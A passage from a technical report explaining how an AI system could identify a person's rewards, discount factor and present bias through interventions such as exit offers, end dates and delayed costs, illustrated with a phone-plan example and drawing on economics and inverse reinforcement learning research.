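The phone subscriber has no action that takes them out of the problem for a known reward, but the assistant can create one. Suppose it makes a single unexpected offer to let the subscriber leave the company for good, in return for something worth a known total m. The choice rule gives

π(exit|s) = exp((m − V⁺(s))/σ) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V⁺(s))/σ),

where V⁺(s) is the value of the situation with the offer available. Dividing one by the other removes V⁺(s):

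Q(s,a) = m + σ log(π(a|s)/π(exit|s)).

The assistant now knows the action values themselves, where watching revealed only the gaps between them. The ordinary value of a situation follows from how often people refuse:

V(s) = m + σ log((1 − π(exit|s))/π(exit|s)).

For example, if a month of keeping plan B is worth 0 and m is 4, the subscriber would accept the offer 14.4% of the time on plan A and 77.3% on plan B. These rates give V(A) = 5.78 and V(B) = 2.77, which differ by 3.008 up to rounding. Under the rival reward, the subscriber would be equally likely to accept on either plan.

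The assistant can find this difference without knowing m, because subtracting one value from the other cancels m. It only has to know that the exit is worth the same on both plans. That would be false if, say, people leaving plan A lost a loyalty discount. If the assistant also knows m, it can find the constant in the reward, which no change to the transition probabilities could reveal. It can then tell whether the subscriber is better off with this company or with the alternative.

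Not every new option is informative. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, researchers can predict the response to a new action if its reward is a weighted average of existing ones. For example, if the assistant added a button that tossed a coin between keeping and applying, the button's reward and consequences would both be averages of those for two actions it already had records of. The exit is useful because it leads to an outcome that the existing actions don't.

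The formula also requires the exit to have its own unobserved extra of the usual size. That is doubtful when the exit means leaving for good and the other decisions are routine. A single offer produces only one answer, so the assistant must make the offer to many people with the same reward to estimate a rate of 14.4%.

It could instead leave the exit open every month. Q would then include the value people place on future chances to leave. The rewards can still be recovered by computing V⁺(s) = m − σ log π(exit|s) for every situation and putting it into the formula of Cao and colleagues.

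### Making the future shorter

The assistant can also change how much the future matters. Suppose plan C has a 50% chance of permanently replacing both plans at the end of each month. Next month's plan then matters only half as often, so the subscriber behaves as if β were 0.25 instead of 0.5. Plan C is equally good for everyone, so it only adds a constant.

When the discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the application rate rises to 34.9% on plan A, because being on the worse plan next month matters less, and falls to 58.3% on plan B. Under the rival reward, neither rate would change. Solving the two-environment equations with these two discount factors again gives V(A) − V(B) = 3.008.

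Rolland and colleagues worked out when a change in discounting alone is enough. For each situation, they subtract the transition probabilities of every other action from those of one reference action. The resulting rows must have rank n − 1. The phone plans need only one independent row, and comparing keeping with applying gives one because the two actions lead to different plans.

This is also the condition under which passive observation identifies a reward that depends only on the situation. The person whose life alternates between summer and winter does not meet it, so changing the discount factor would also fail to show which season they prefer.

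The calculation depends on knowing both discount factors, and a wrong guess may still fit the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines this in a small artificial problem with two people who share a reward but discount the future differently. It reports that for every pair of assumed discount factors, exactly one reward (up to a constant) explained both people's behaviour. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. The next section covers how an assistant could learn β.

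### Setting an end date

A fixed end date can be even more informative. If plan C is certain to replace both plans next month, the subscriber's choice this month has no lasting consequences. The application rates, 52.9% on plan A and 40% on plan B, therefore directly reveal the differences in immediate reward.

The remaining information comes from the month before the final one, when the subscriber applies in 20.8% of cases on plan A and 74.1% on plan B. On plan B, the log odds of applying are 1.455 higher than in the final month. Dividing by β shows that starting the final month on plan A is worth 2.910 more than starting it on plan B. The final month's choices reveal how much of this comes from being able to choose between keeping and applying. After accounting for that, a month of keeping plan A is worth 2.667 more than a month of keeping plan B, which is the true difference.

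Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the general class of problems with an end date. They distinguish between knowing how someone ranks whole histories (complete sequences of situations and actions) and knowing the reward of each step. When the outcome of every action is certain and everyone starts in the same place, choices always reveal the ranking of histories. The total reward of a history is the sum of its step rewards, so the step rewards can be found by solving a set of linear equations if the possible histories are varied enough.

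When outcomes are random, a person's choices may not reveal even how they rank histories. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action leads to every situation with equal probability, and one situation is worth 10 more than the rest. The person prefers that situation but can't make it more likely, so they choose among their actions at random, just as they would if all situations were equally good.

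Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and to cases where ending in each situation has a known value. They require that every situation be possible at the last choice, and that different sequences of actions produce n independent patterns of discounted time spent in the situations.

If outcomes are certain and the person can stay in the starting situation and reach every other situation within d steps, then d + 1 periods are enough. Someone on plan A can stay there or reach plan B in one step, so two months are enough, as in the calculation above.

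End dates have drawbacks too. Each one produces only one final choice per person, so the assistant needs to watch many people or many repetitions. The reward must also stay the same as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can vary freely with the date, the values are as arbitrary as they were under passive observation. A subscriber who stops bothering with forms because the plans are about to close would break this assumption.

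The end must also make the two plans equal, or leave a difference the assistant already knows. If the company only announced that this was the last chance to switch, the choice would matter more than usual, because the subscriber would have to keep the chosen plan indefinitely.

### Complete control over the environment

Amin and Singh asked how quickly an experimenter who can make any action lead to any situation could learn the reward. The person in their model always takes the best action, and the reward depends only on the situation. Their method has two stages.

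The first stage finds the best and worst situations with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the situations and, in each one, lets the person either stay or move to the other situation in the pair. Someone who stays must like that situation at least as much as the alternative. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. With d situations, finding the best takes about log₂ d rounds, and finding the worst takes about log₂ d more.

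In the second stage, the experimenter makes the best and worst situations permanent, so the person can't leave once they enter one. In each of the other situations, the person can either stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α the next time if the person accepts and lowers it if they refuse.

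Each answer halves the range in which the person's point of indifference can lie. If the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a situation is worth 1 − α at the point of indifference. The experimenter can again test all the situations at once.

The number of experiments therefore grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept. For 1,000 situations and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments would be enough: 10 to find the best situation, 10 to find the worst, and 7 for the gambles.

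A noisy person is easier to learn from in one respect, because their choice frequencies directly show the strength of each preference. This is why Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments, even when the reward also depends on the action. Someone who always takes the best action gives only a yes or no to each gamble, so the experimenter has to narrow down the strength of a preference over successive gambles. But estimating choice frequencies takes many observations, while Amin and Singh's person has to answer each question only once.

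Amin and Singh considered this much control unrealistic. Although a phone company can ignore a form, it can't make a subscriber gamble between the best and worst months of their life. The second half of their paper gives the experimenter a limited menu of environments and a method for choosing among them, which a later section of this report discusses.

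## How can an assistant learn how much a person values the future?

The assistant could learn the subscriber's reward from the experiments in the previous section only because it already knew that the discount factor β was 0.5. When applications from plan B stopped working, the assistant divided the drop in the log odds of applying there by β to find how much more plan A was worth. If it had used a discount factor of 0.9, it would have concluded that a month of keeping plan A was 1.330 better than a month of keeping plan B, about half the true difference of 2.667.

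Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies of dynamic discrete choice assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

To measure β, an observer can look for something that changes a person's prospects but not today's reward, and see whether the person chooses differently today. A person who doesn't care about the future won't react. The assumption that today's reward is unaffected is called an exclusion restriction.

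Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord give a simple example in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. A woman is a novice, a learner or a seasoned worker, and in each period she either works or shirks. Shirking is worth 0. Working is worth −0.5 to novices and learners, and 0.5 to seasoned workers. Working raises her experience by one level 75% of the time. Shirking lowers it by one level half of the time, unless she is a novice.

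If she ignored the future, she would work 38% of the time both as a novice and as a learner. With a discount factor of 0.8, she works 44% of the time as a novice and 56% as a learner, because a learner is one step from the pleasant level and has experience to lose. The immediate reward is the same at both levels, so the difference can only come from the future rewards she expects.

But a small gap could mean that she cares little about the future or that her prospects at the two levels are similar. To distinguish these explanations, the observer has to measure how much the prospects differ.

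### The restriction on "current values"

Magnac and Thesmar proposed the first solution in 2002. Set the noise scale σ to 1 and pick a reference action a\*. The choice rule gives V(s) = Q(s,a\*) − log π(a\*|s). The last term is what the person gains by being free to choose something other than a\*, and the observer can calculate it from the choice probabilities. Substituting this for V gives

log(π(a|s)/π(a\*|s)) = U(s,a) + β Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a\*)] [−log π(a\*|s')],

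where

U(s,a) = r(s,a) − r(s,a\*) + β Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a\*)] Q(s',a\*).

Magnac and Thesmar call U the "current value" and assume that it is the same in two situations. Subtracting one situation's equation from the other's then removes U, leaving a known number on the left and β times a known number on the right. Dividing the first number by the second gives β, unless the second is zero.

Despite its name, the current value includes part of the future. If keeping is the reference action, U(A, switch) compares applying now and then keeping plan B for a month with keeping plan A for two months. In both cases, the subscriber chooses freely afterwards. It is hard to see how an assistant could know whether this difference was the same in two situations. Abbring and Daljord object that these comparisons don't match choices people normally face, and that most events that change a person's prospects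 would also change the current value. They add that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result to justify a restriction on the reward, which the result doesn't cover.

### A restriction on the reward itself

Abbring and Daljord assume instead that an action has the same immediate reward in two situations, so r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a). This is much easier to judge. They also set the reward of the reference action to zero in every situation, although their method works for any known pattern of rewards, up to a constant. As an earlier section showed, the values then satisfy

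V(s) = −log π(a\*|s) + β Σ P(s'|s,a\*)V(s').

For any trial value of β, the observer can solve this equation using only the observed choices and transition probabilities. Call the solution V_β, and let

G_β(s) = Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a\*)] V_β(s').

This is how much better the person's prospects are after action a than after a\*. The log odds of taking a are r(s,a) + βG_β(s). Subtracting the log odds in s₂ from those in s₁ removes the reward:

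log(π(a|s₁)/π(a\*|s₁)) − log(π(a|s₂)/π(a\*|s₂)) = β[G_β(s₁) − G_β(s₂)].

Econometricians call this a moment condition. Only β is unknown, so the observer can try every value from 0 up to 1 and keep those that make the two sides equal.

More than one discount factor may fit a person's choices. Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the set of values that fit is discrete, meaning there are gaps between them. Only finitely many lie below any limit short of 1, such as 0.99.

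In their example with three situations and two actions, the left-hand side is 0.040, and discount factors (β) of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. If β is 0.34, the difference in prospects between the two situations is about 0.118. If β is 0.95, the distant future counts for more and offsets most of the near-term difference, leaving about 0.042. Multiplying by β gives 0.040 in both cases. So the observed choices could come from a very impatient person whose prospects differ a lot or a patient person whose prospects differ little. Under Magnac and Thesmar's restriction, the same data would give a single discount factor, 0.31, but only because it assumes away the part of the future that causes the ambiguity.

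A second exclusion restriction can help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With a finite sample, however, the estimated solutions were 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The resulting confidence set ran from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91, which ruled out moderate patience but left open whether the person was very impatient or quite patient.

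Data can also refute an exclusion restriction. Suppose the assistant assumed that keeping either plan is worth zero and that applying is worth the same on both. The plans would then differ only in name, so the subscriber would apply equally often on each, whatever the discount factor. Application rates of 20% and 75% contradict that prediction.

### When only one discount factor fits

The extra solutions arise because today's choice can affect the person's prospects long after next period. If those effects disappear quickly, fewer solutions are possible. Abbring and Daljord use a version of finite dependence to show this. Suppose one person takes action a now, another takes the reference action, and both then take the reference action for the next ρ periods. If the two then have the same probability of being in each situation, today's choice no longer matters. When this holds for both situations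 being compared, at most ρ discount factors fit the observed choices.

Engine replacement is a case with ρ = 1. Suppose Harold Zurcher either runs a bus for another month and then replaces the engine, or replaces it now and again next month. Either way, he ends up with a new engine. The two paths' prospects differ for only one period, so the right-hand side of the moment condition is β times a known number, and only one β fits. The same is true of problems in which stopping is permanent, such as a firm's decision to close for good.

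The exclusion restriction still has to hold. For the buses, running costs would have to be the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable. Today's choice must also affect the future. A firm that could enter and leave a market for free would just maximise each month's profit, so an assistant could not learn how patient it is from its behaviour.

The phone plans lack this property. If the subscriber always keeps their plan after this month, this month's application determines which plan they are on years later. Applying every month doesn't remove the difference either.

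When a problem has finite dependence with ρ = 1, at most one value of β fits, but a problem without this property can also have a single answer. In the example of the novice and the learner, the effect of working never fully disappears, yet only β = 0.80 fits because the right-hand side of the moment condition rises steadily with β.

### Finding β from the failed applications

An experiment can supply a better exclusion restriction than passive observation, because the assistant can compare the same situation before and after a change. Suppose again that the company announces that applications from plan B will now fail. For a subscriber on plan A, keeping and applying still feel the same and lead to the same plans. But being on plan B has become less attractive, and the application rate on plan A falls from 20% to 10.44%.

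Let ΔV(A) and ΔV(B) be the changes in the values of the two plans, and let L be the change in the log odds of applying on plan A. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

L = β[ΔV(B) − ΔV(A)].

The assistant can measure the bracket from how often the subscriber keeps each plan. Keeping plan A leads back to plan A, so the formula of Cao and colleagues gives

r(A, keep) = log π(keep|A) + (1 − β)V(A).

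The reward has not changed, so the change in log π(keep|A) must equal −(1 − β)ΔV(A). The corresponding change on plan B is −(1 − β)ΔV(B), because keeping plan B still leads to plan B. Let K be the change in log π(keep|A) minus the change in log π(keep|B). Then

K = (1 − β)[ΔV(B) − ΔV(A)].

Adding the two equations shows that K + L is the whole bracket, and therefore

β = L/(K + L).

In the example,

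L = log(0.1044/0.8956) − log(0.2/0.8) = −0.763,

K = log(0.8956/0.8) − log(0.6/0.25) = −0.763,

so β = 0.763/1.525 = 0.5. The assistant doesn't have to set any reward to zero, because it compares each reward only with itself. It doesn't need the noise scale σ either, since σ affects L and K in the same proportion.

The table shows what the assistant would expect under other discount factors if it knew the original application rates and the new rate of 40% on plan B.

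| Assumed β | Predicted application rate on plan A | Implied advantage of a month of keeping plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.0% | 5.675 |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 2.667 |
| 0.75 | 3.1% | 1.665 |
| 0.9 | 0.07% | 1.330 |

The predicted rate falls steadily as β rises, so only one β fits. But the assistant now needs the response on plan A to estimate β, so it can no longer use that response to check the model, as it could when it knew β. It would notice a problem only if the estimate fell outside the range from 0 to 1. If the subscriber only half believed the announcement, for instance, the assistant might get a plausible but wrong discount factor.

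It also needs a fair amount of data. With a β of 0.4, the predicted rate on plan A would be 12.9%. Even if the assistant knew all the other rates exactly, it would need about 650 months of records from plan A to distinguish 12.9% from 10.4% with reasonable confidence. Subscribers leave plan A after about ten months on average under the new rules, so the assistant would need to follow nearly 70 people.

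### Payments now and later

An assistant can also announce a change that starts later. Suppose it offers some subscribers on plan A $10 for applying today, and offers others $10 next month if they are on plan B by then. Assume as before that $10 is worth one unit. The first offer raises the log odds of applying by 1, which brings the application rate to 40.5%. The second raises the value of being on plan B next month by one unit, but the subscriber discounts that value by β, so the log odds rise by only 0.5 and the application rate rises to 29.2%.

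The ratio of the two increases is β. The assistant doesn't need to know what $10 is worth, because that value cancels too. The assistant still can't learn from payments how much the subscriber prefers plan A, for the reason given in the previous section, but it can learn how much the subscriber discounts the future.

The weakness of this method is that people don't have to spend money when they receive it. A subscriber with savings may hardly care whether $10 arrives this month or next, even if they are very impatient about the annoyance of forms. A subscriber who is short of cash this week may care a great deal. The failed applications avoid this problem because nobody can save a month on plan A for later.

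### End dates and fresh starts

An assistant can also learn the discount factor β from choices made near an end date. According to a common argument, choices in the last period reveal the rewards, because the future no longer matters, and choices in the period before it then reveal β. Abbring and Daljord turn this into a theorem. If an action has the same reward at two dates, the number of discount factors that fit the person's choices is at most the number of periods left after the earlier date. If the two dates are the last two periods, at most one discount factor fits.

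But the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the reward of one action. In the phone-plan example, where plan C will replace both plans, the subscriber's choices in the final month show how they feel about applying compared with keeping, but not how much better they find plan A than plan B. Their choices the month before show only that β times the advantage of starting the final month on plan A is 1.455. A more patient subscriber with a weaker preference for plan A could make the same choices in both months.

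A third month resolves this. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, study people whose reward stays the same while their horizon shortens. Comparing two dates removes the reward, and comparing the next two shows how quickly the values are changing. For the phone plans, their result takes almost the same form as the earlier formula. Number the last three months 1, 2 and 3, and use subscripts to show which months L and K compare:

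β = L₁₂/(K₂₃ + L₂₃) = 0.0477/(−1.3596 + 1.4551) = 0.5.

This method also doesn't need the end to make the plans equally good, as the previous section required, because the formula holds whatever the plans are worth after the third month.

In Liu and Lin's example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine as its contract runs down. On three successive dates, it repairs a worn machine with probabilities of 57.7%, 60.2% and 67.3%. These probabilities, together with those for a machine in good condition, imply a discount factor of exactly 0.80. With only the first two dates, any discount factor would fit. Problems with more situations can require four or five dates, and if choices don't change over time, the discount factor can't be identified from any number of dates.

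This approach can need a huge amount of data. A subscriber on plan B applies 75.0% of the time two months before the end and 74.1% of the time one month before. An assistant would have to observe about 9,000 subscribers to show that the second rate differs from the first. The rates are close because the subscriber's current plan has little effect on which plan they will be on later. The chance of being on plan A next month is 80% for someone now on plan A and 75% for someone now on plan B. In one of Liu and Lin's simulations, the typical error in the estimated discount factor was still 0.055 with a million simulated histories.

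A fresh start is more useful here. Suppose the company makes a single unexpected offer to move the subscriber at once to a new plan, with the same paperwork whichever plan they have now. Like the exit in the previous section, this offer leads to the same outcome from both plans, so we can calculate from the share of people on each plan who refuse it that V(A) − V(B) is 3.008.

This calculation doesn't involve β. The failed applications gave β[V(A) − V(B)] = 1.504, and dividing this by V(A) − V(B) gives β = 0.5. The assistant no longer needs the response on plan A to estimate β, so it can use that response to check the model again. This requires one more exclusion restriction, that accepting the offer must feel the same on both plans.

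### What field studies have found

Governments and companies have run natural versions of these experiments. From 2006, the Flemish government in Belgium subsidised the electricity that households produced with solar panels. Early adopters received €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. By the end of 2012, new adopters received €90 per megawatt-hour for 10 years. The government announced its cuts in advance, usually by a few months, and applied them only to new installations.

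In *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, De Groote and Verboven (2018) used changes in solar panel subsidies to estimate how households discounted the future. Households pay for panels upfront and receive the subsidies later, so a change in the subsidies affects only the future benefits of installing. An approaching cut also makes waiting less attractive without changing what a household gains by installing this month and, as expected, installations peaked just before the cuts.

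The estimated monthly discount factor was 0.9884, which corresponds to a real interest rate of about 15% a year, compared with a market rate of about 3%. Households were willing to pay only about 50 cents upfront for benefits worth one euro at the market rate. De Groote and Verboven calculate that the government could have saved €1.9 billion, or 51% of what it spent, by paying the subsidy upfront.

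They also point out that the households may have been mistrustful instead of impatient. A household that discounted at the market rate but saw a 0.9% chance each month that the subsidies would stop for good would have valued them the same way an impatient household would. Some suspicion would have been reasonable, since in 2015 the grid operators introduced an annual fee of €92 per kilowatt of panels, partly to recover the cost of the subsidies. Any assistant that announces a future change faces the same difficulty, because people who doubt the announcement look impatient.

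Yao, Mela and colleagues (2012), in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, used a change in a Chinese phone company's contracts. Customers had been paying by the minute, so a call early in the month had no effect on the price of later calls. The company then offered plans with a monthly allowance of minutes to a randomly selected group. The 284 customers in the main analysis had chosen a plan that cost 98 yuan (about $14) for 450 minutes and 0.40 yuan for each extra minute. A call early in the month could now make a later one more expensive.

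The researchers inferred how much customers valued calls from periods when the future didn't matter, namely the months of per-minute pricing and the last six days of a month on the allowance. They then used the rest of that month to estimate a discount factor of 0.90 a week, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. Without the periods in which the future didn't matter, the estimate was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.52, so they could not rule out either 0 or 1.

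They also tried fixing the weekly discount factor at 0.995, a conventional value. This lowered the estimated sensitivity to price by 16%, because the model had to account for supposedly patient customers who kept running out of minutes. The wrong assumption about patience therefore distorted the estimate of the reward. The opposite mistake is also possible, since customers who simply lost track of their minutes would look impatient.

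Abbring and Daljord describe a similar design in a 2018 study by Rossi of a petrol reward scheme. Customers earned points by buying petrol and could exchange them for rewards at certain thresholds. They bought petrol more often as their points built up. If a purchase is equally enjoyable however many points a customer has, the increase must come from the reward getting closer in time. Even then, more than one discount factor might fit. If people enjoy watching their points approach a target, the exclusion restriction fails and the researcher will overestimate their impatience.

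When no exact equality is believable, weaker assumptions can still give a range for the discount factor. Hao and colleagues restrict the shape of the reward, for example by assuming that farmers never do worse in a more profitable market. Their method doesn't require knowing the reward of any action in advance. They applied it to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, the discount factor was between 0.681 and 0.848.

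The last column of the table converts the three results into the value today of one unit of satisfaction a year from now.

| Study | Decision | Estimated discount factor | Value of one unit a year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Groote and Verboven | When to install solar panels | 0.9884 a month | 0.87 |
| Yao and colleagues | How to spread out phone calls | 0.90 a week | 0.004 |
| Hao and colleagues | Which crop to plant | 0.681 to 0.848 a year | 0.68 to 0.85 |

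It's hard to believe that phone users cared 200 times less about next year than solar households did. A weekly discount factor may not hold over a whole year, for example because people give special weight to the present. An assistant that has learned someone's β from their phone calls therefore shouldn't use it to advise them on solar panels. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends exclusion restrictions to the case of present bias, which the next section discusses.

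Discount factors can also differ between people making the same decision. When Yao and colleagues estimated them separately for each customer, the median was 0.87 and the standard deviation was 0.26, although part of that spread came from having few observations per customer. This variation is a problem for an assistant that has to pool many subscribers to get enough data, because average application rates from a mixed group may not give the group's average β.

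*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* presents two algorithms for people who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. Both find a common reward and individual discount factors that reproduce everyone's behaviour. But as the previous section mentioned, many wrong combinations also reproduce it. If the assistant can sort subscribers into groups with similar patience, it can use the failed applications to avoid this problem. It can calculate L/(K + L) for each group from that group's behaviour before and after the announcement, without assuming anything about how patient the others are.

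## Can changed choices reveal temptation and present bias?

The methods in the previous section assume that a person discounts every month of delay at the same rate. But many people seem to give extra weight to the present. They plan to start exercising next week, then put it off again when next week comes. Someone with a constant discount rate who prefers a plan a month ahead will still prefer it on the day, unless they have learned something new or their tastes have changed.

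### Present bias

The usual model multiplies all future satisfaction by an extra present-bias factor b, between 0 and 1. In period t the person maximises

r(t) + b[βr(t+1) + β²r(t+2) + β³r(t+3) + …].

Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They usually write β for the present-bias factor and δ for the ordinary discount factor, but here b is the present-bias factor and β is still the ordinary discount factor. With b = 0.7 and a daily β of 0.99, tomorrow's satisfaction counts 0.693 times as much as today's and the next day's counts 0.686 times as much, so nearly all the discounting happens between today and tomorrow.

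Present bias might partly explain the weekly discount factor of 0.90 that Yao and colleagues estimated from phone calls. If people multiply the value of all future payoffs by b = 0.9, and their weekly discount factor β is close to 1, a payoff next week would be worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff next year not much less.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one period later has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0. The paper uses a different discount function, but the example also works with b = 0.5 and β so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 + 0.5(−16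 + 30) = 6. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

What people do next depends on how well they predict their own behavior. A naive person expects to carry out the plan, so they join and then never exercise. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and doesn't join. Many people may be in between, expecting some bias but less than they have. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

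### Why one record of choices is not enough

A person who never joins a gym may be present-biased and aware of it (sophisticated), or may dislike exercise. A member who never goes may be present-biased and unaware of it (naive), or may have become busier since joining.

The same ambiguity appears in the model of noisy choice. Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out how a sophisticated person chooses. Rearranging those equations gives a version of the formula of Cao and colleagues:

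r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − bβ E(s,a) − (1 − b)β Σ π(a'|s) E(s,a'),

where E(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') is the expected value of the next situation, V is discounted without the bias, and the last sum runs over the available actions a'. With b = 1 this is the original formula. An observer can now pick any b, any β and any values V, and the formula supplies a reward that fits the choices. If every V(s) is zero, the result is the rival reward log π from the earlier phone-plan example, which therefore fits at any degree of present bias.

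### Changing when a cost arrives

An assistant can separate b from β by changing the date of a consequence. Suppose the phone company makes a one-off, unexpected announcement that anyone who applies to switch this month must also complete a tedious survey, which lowers the subscriber's satisfaction by one unit. If the survey is due today, next month or in two months, the log odds of applying fall by 1, bβ or bβ² respectively.

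The table compares two subscribers on plan A who both apply 20% of the time without the survey.

| Survey due | b = 1, β = 0.5 | b = 0.625, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Next month | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| In two months | 16.3% | 14.4% |

The first two dates can't distinguish the subscribers, because bβ is 0.5 for both, so the assistant needs the third. If D₀, D₁ and D₂ are the three drops in log odds, then β = D₂/D₁ and b = D₁²/(D₀D₂). The assistant doesn't need to know how unpleasant the survey is, but it needs a lot of data. Even if it knew everything else, it would have to observe about 1,300 subscribers to distinguish 16.3% from 14.4%.

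A survey works better than a payment for measuring present bias because people needn't spend money on the day it arrives. This may be why several recent experiments have found little or no present bias over money. *How Soon Is Now?* raises another possible reason. To make early and late payments equally convenient, experimenters often delayed even the earliest payment slightly, so no payment was immediate.

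The survey should also follow with certainty. In a laboratory experiment, Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when consequences were certain. An assistant that tested people with lotteries might therefore underestimate their present bias in ordinary life.

This experiment measures the bias but does not show whether the subscriber foresees it, because naive and sophisticated people would answer the survey the same way.

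### What the timing of a task reveals

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves that, without further assumptions, we can learn nothing about b or β from when a person does a task. Researchers have nonetheless used procrastination as evidence of present bias, because it seems like natural evidence.

In one model, a person can complete a task once before a deadline, and the net benefit of doing it is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. The person does the task when today's benefit exceeds the value of waiting. Whatever their bias, they become more likely to act as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances of a better day remain. Conversely, any pattern of completion rates that never falls fits every combination of b and β, for both sophisticated and fully naive people, if the observer assumes a suitable distribution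 of benefits. A biased person waits because acting now is unpleasant, but an unbiased person may wait just as long if the net benefit varies enough to make a better day likely.

Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with a parking fine due within 30 days. One person has no present bias, the other has b = 0.8, and their distributions of hassle differ slightly. Their chances of paying differ by at most half a percentage point on any day, and both reach just over 73% on the last day.

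Assuming a convenient distribution produces an estimate, but it may be wrong. In another example, a person with no bias has five days to act, and the benefits follow a uniform distribution. The analyst knows the benefits' mean and variance, the exact completion rates and the true β, but assumes the wrong shape for the distribution. The estimates of b then range from 0.56 to 0.82. The lowest estimates come from assuming the extreme value distribution, which is standard in dynamic discrete choice.

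Asking people each day what they would pay to keep the task open gives the analyst more information. As the deadline nears, the value of waiting falls quickly for someone hoping the task will be easier on a later day, and more slowly for someone who just wants to avoid it today. In the same example, five days of answers narrow b only to between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows β. Twenty days of answers give a precise estimate of b if the analyst knows β, but an analyst who doesn't know β still can't rule out a b of 0.84.

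### When a change of mind shows inconsistency

In another common test, people choose in advance and can later revise their choice. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about 50% of people chose a healthy snack for the following week. When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose a healthy snack.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that perfectly consistent people could also produce these figures, without any temptation. Suppose that a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on 80% of days, and on the other 20% they feel stuffed and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone choosing in advance who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about 50% choose the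 healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day. So about 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. Suppose the options lie on a scale, such as how much work to do today, and people like options less the further they are from their favourite. We can then rule out consistency only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair of options. Here 20% still chose the healthy snack, so we can't rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study that found such a reversal.

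The evidence is against an assistant assuming that moods don't matter and attributing all revisions to stable bias. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) measured twice people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food. Strack and Taubinsky report that the correlations between the two measurements were between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) used an experiment designed to separate inconsistency from tastes that change with the date, and found that at least half of the subjects were time consistent.

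Prices solve much of this problem. Suppose a person would give up $1, payable much later, to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one next week. On the day, they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead 80% of the time, and $5 to get the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, they then value the healthy snack at $0.20 more than the unhealthy one, whereas a consistent person's average would still be $1. This comparison assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whether or not they are hungry.

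Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this idea to study unpleasant work. Before the day of the work, people discount both the effort and the later pay by a factor b. On the day, they discount only the pay. If a person with b = 0.8 asks in advance for $8 to do a task, they would therefore ask for $10 on average on the day. Dividing $8 by $10 gives b.

### Longer records and known endings

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to identify present bias from ordinary choices. They used exclusion restrictions, the approach the previous section described for β, and applied their model to women's decisions about mammograms. They claimed that the model was "generically" identified, which normally means identified except in rare coincidences.

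Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the original paper's definition of "generic identification" is too weak, because it covers both a model that the data always identify and one that they never identify. They also found the paper's identification proof incorrect and incomplete. Exclusion restrictions can still narrow the possible present-bias factors of a sophisticated person to a set, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows.

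Tsubota's method instead relies on an approaching end date and an unchanging reward, as the end-date method for β in the previous section does. The monthly change in the log probability of an action equals a weighted sum of three quantities that the observer can calculate, with weights of 1, (1 − b)/b and −1/(bβ). With data from enough months, the observer can solve for the weights and then for b and β. For n situations, the method needs at least 3n − 1 dates, which is five months for the two phone plans. The observer must also know that n − 1 pairs of rewards are equal, for example that an application is equally annoying on both plans.

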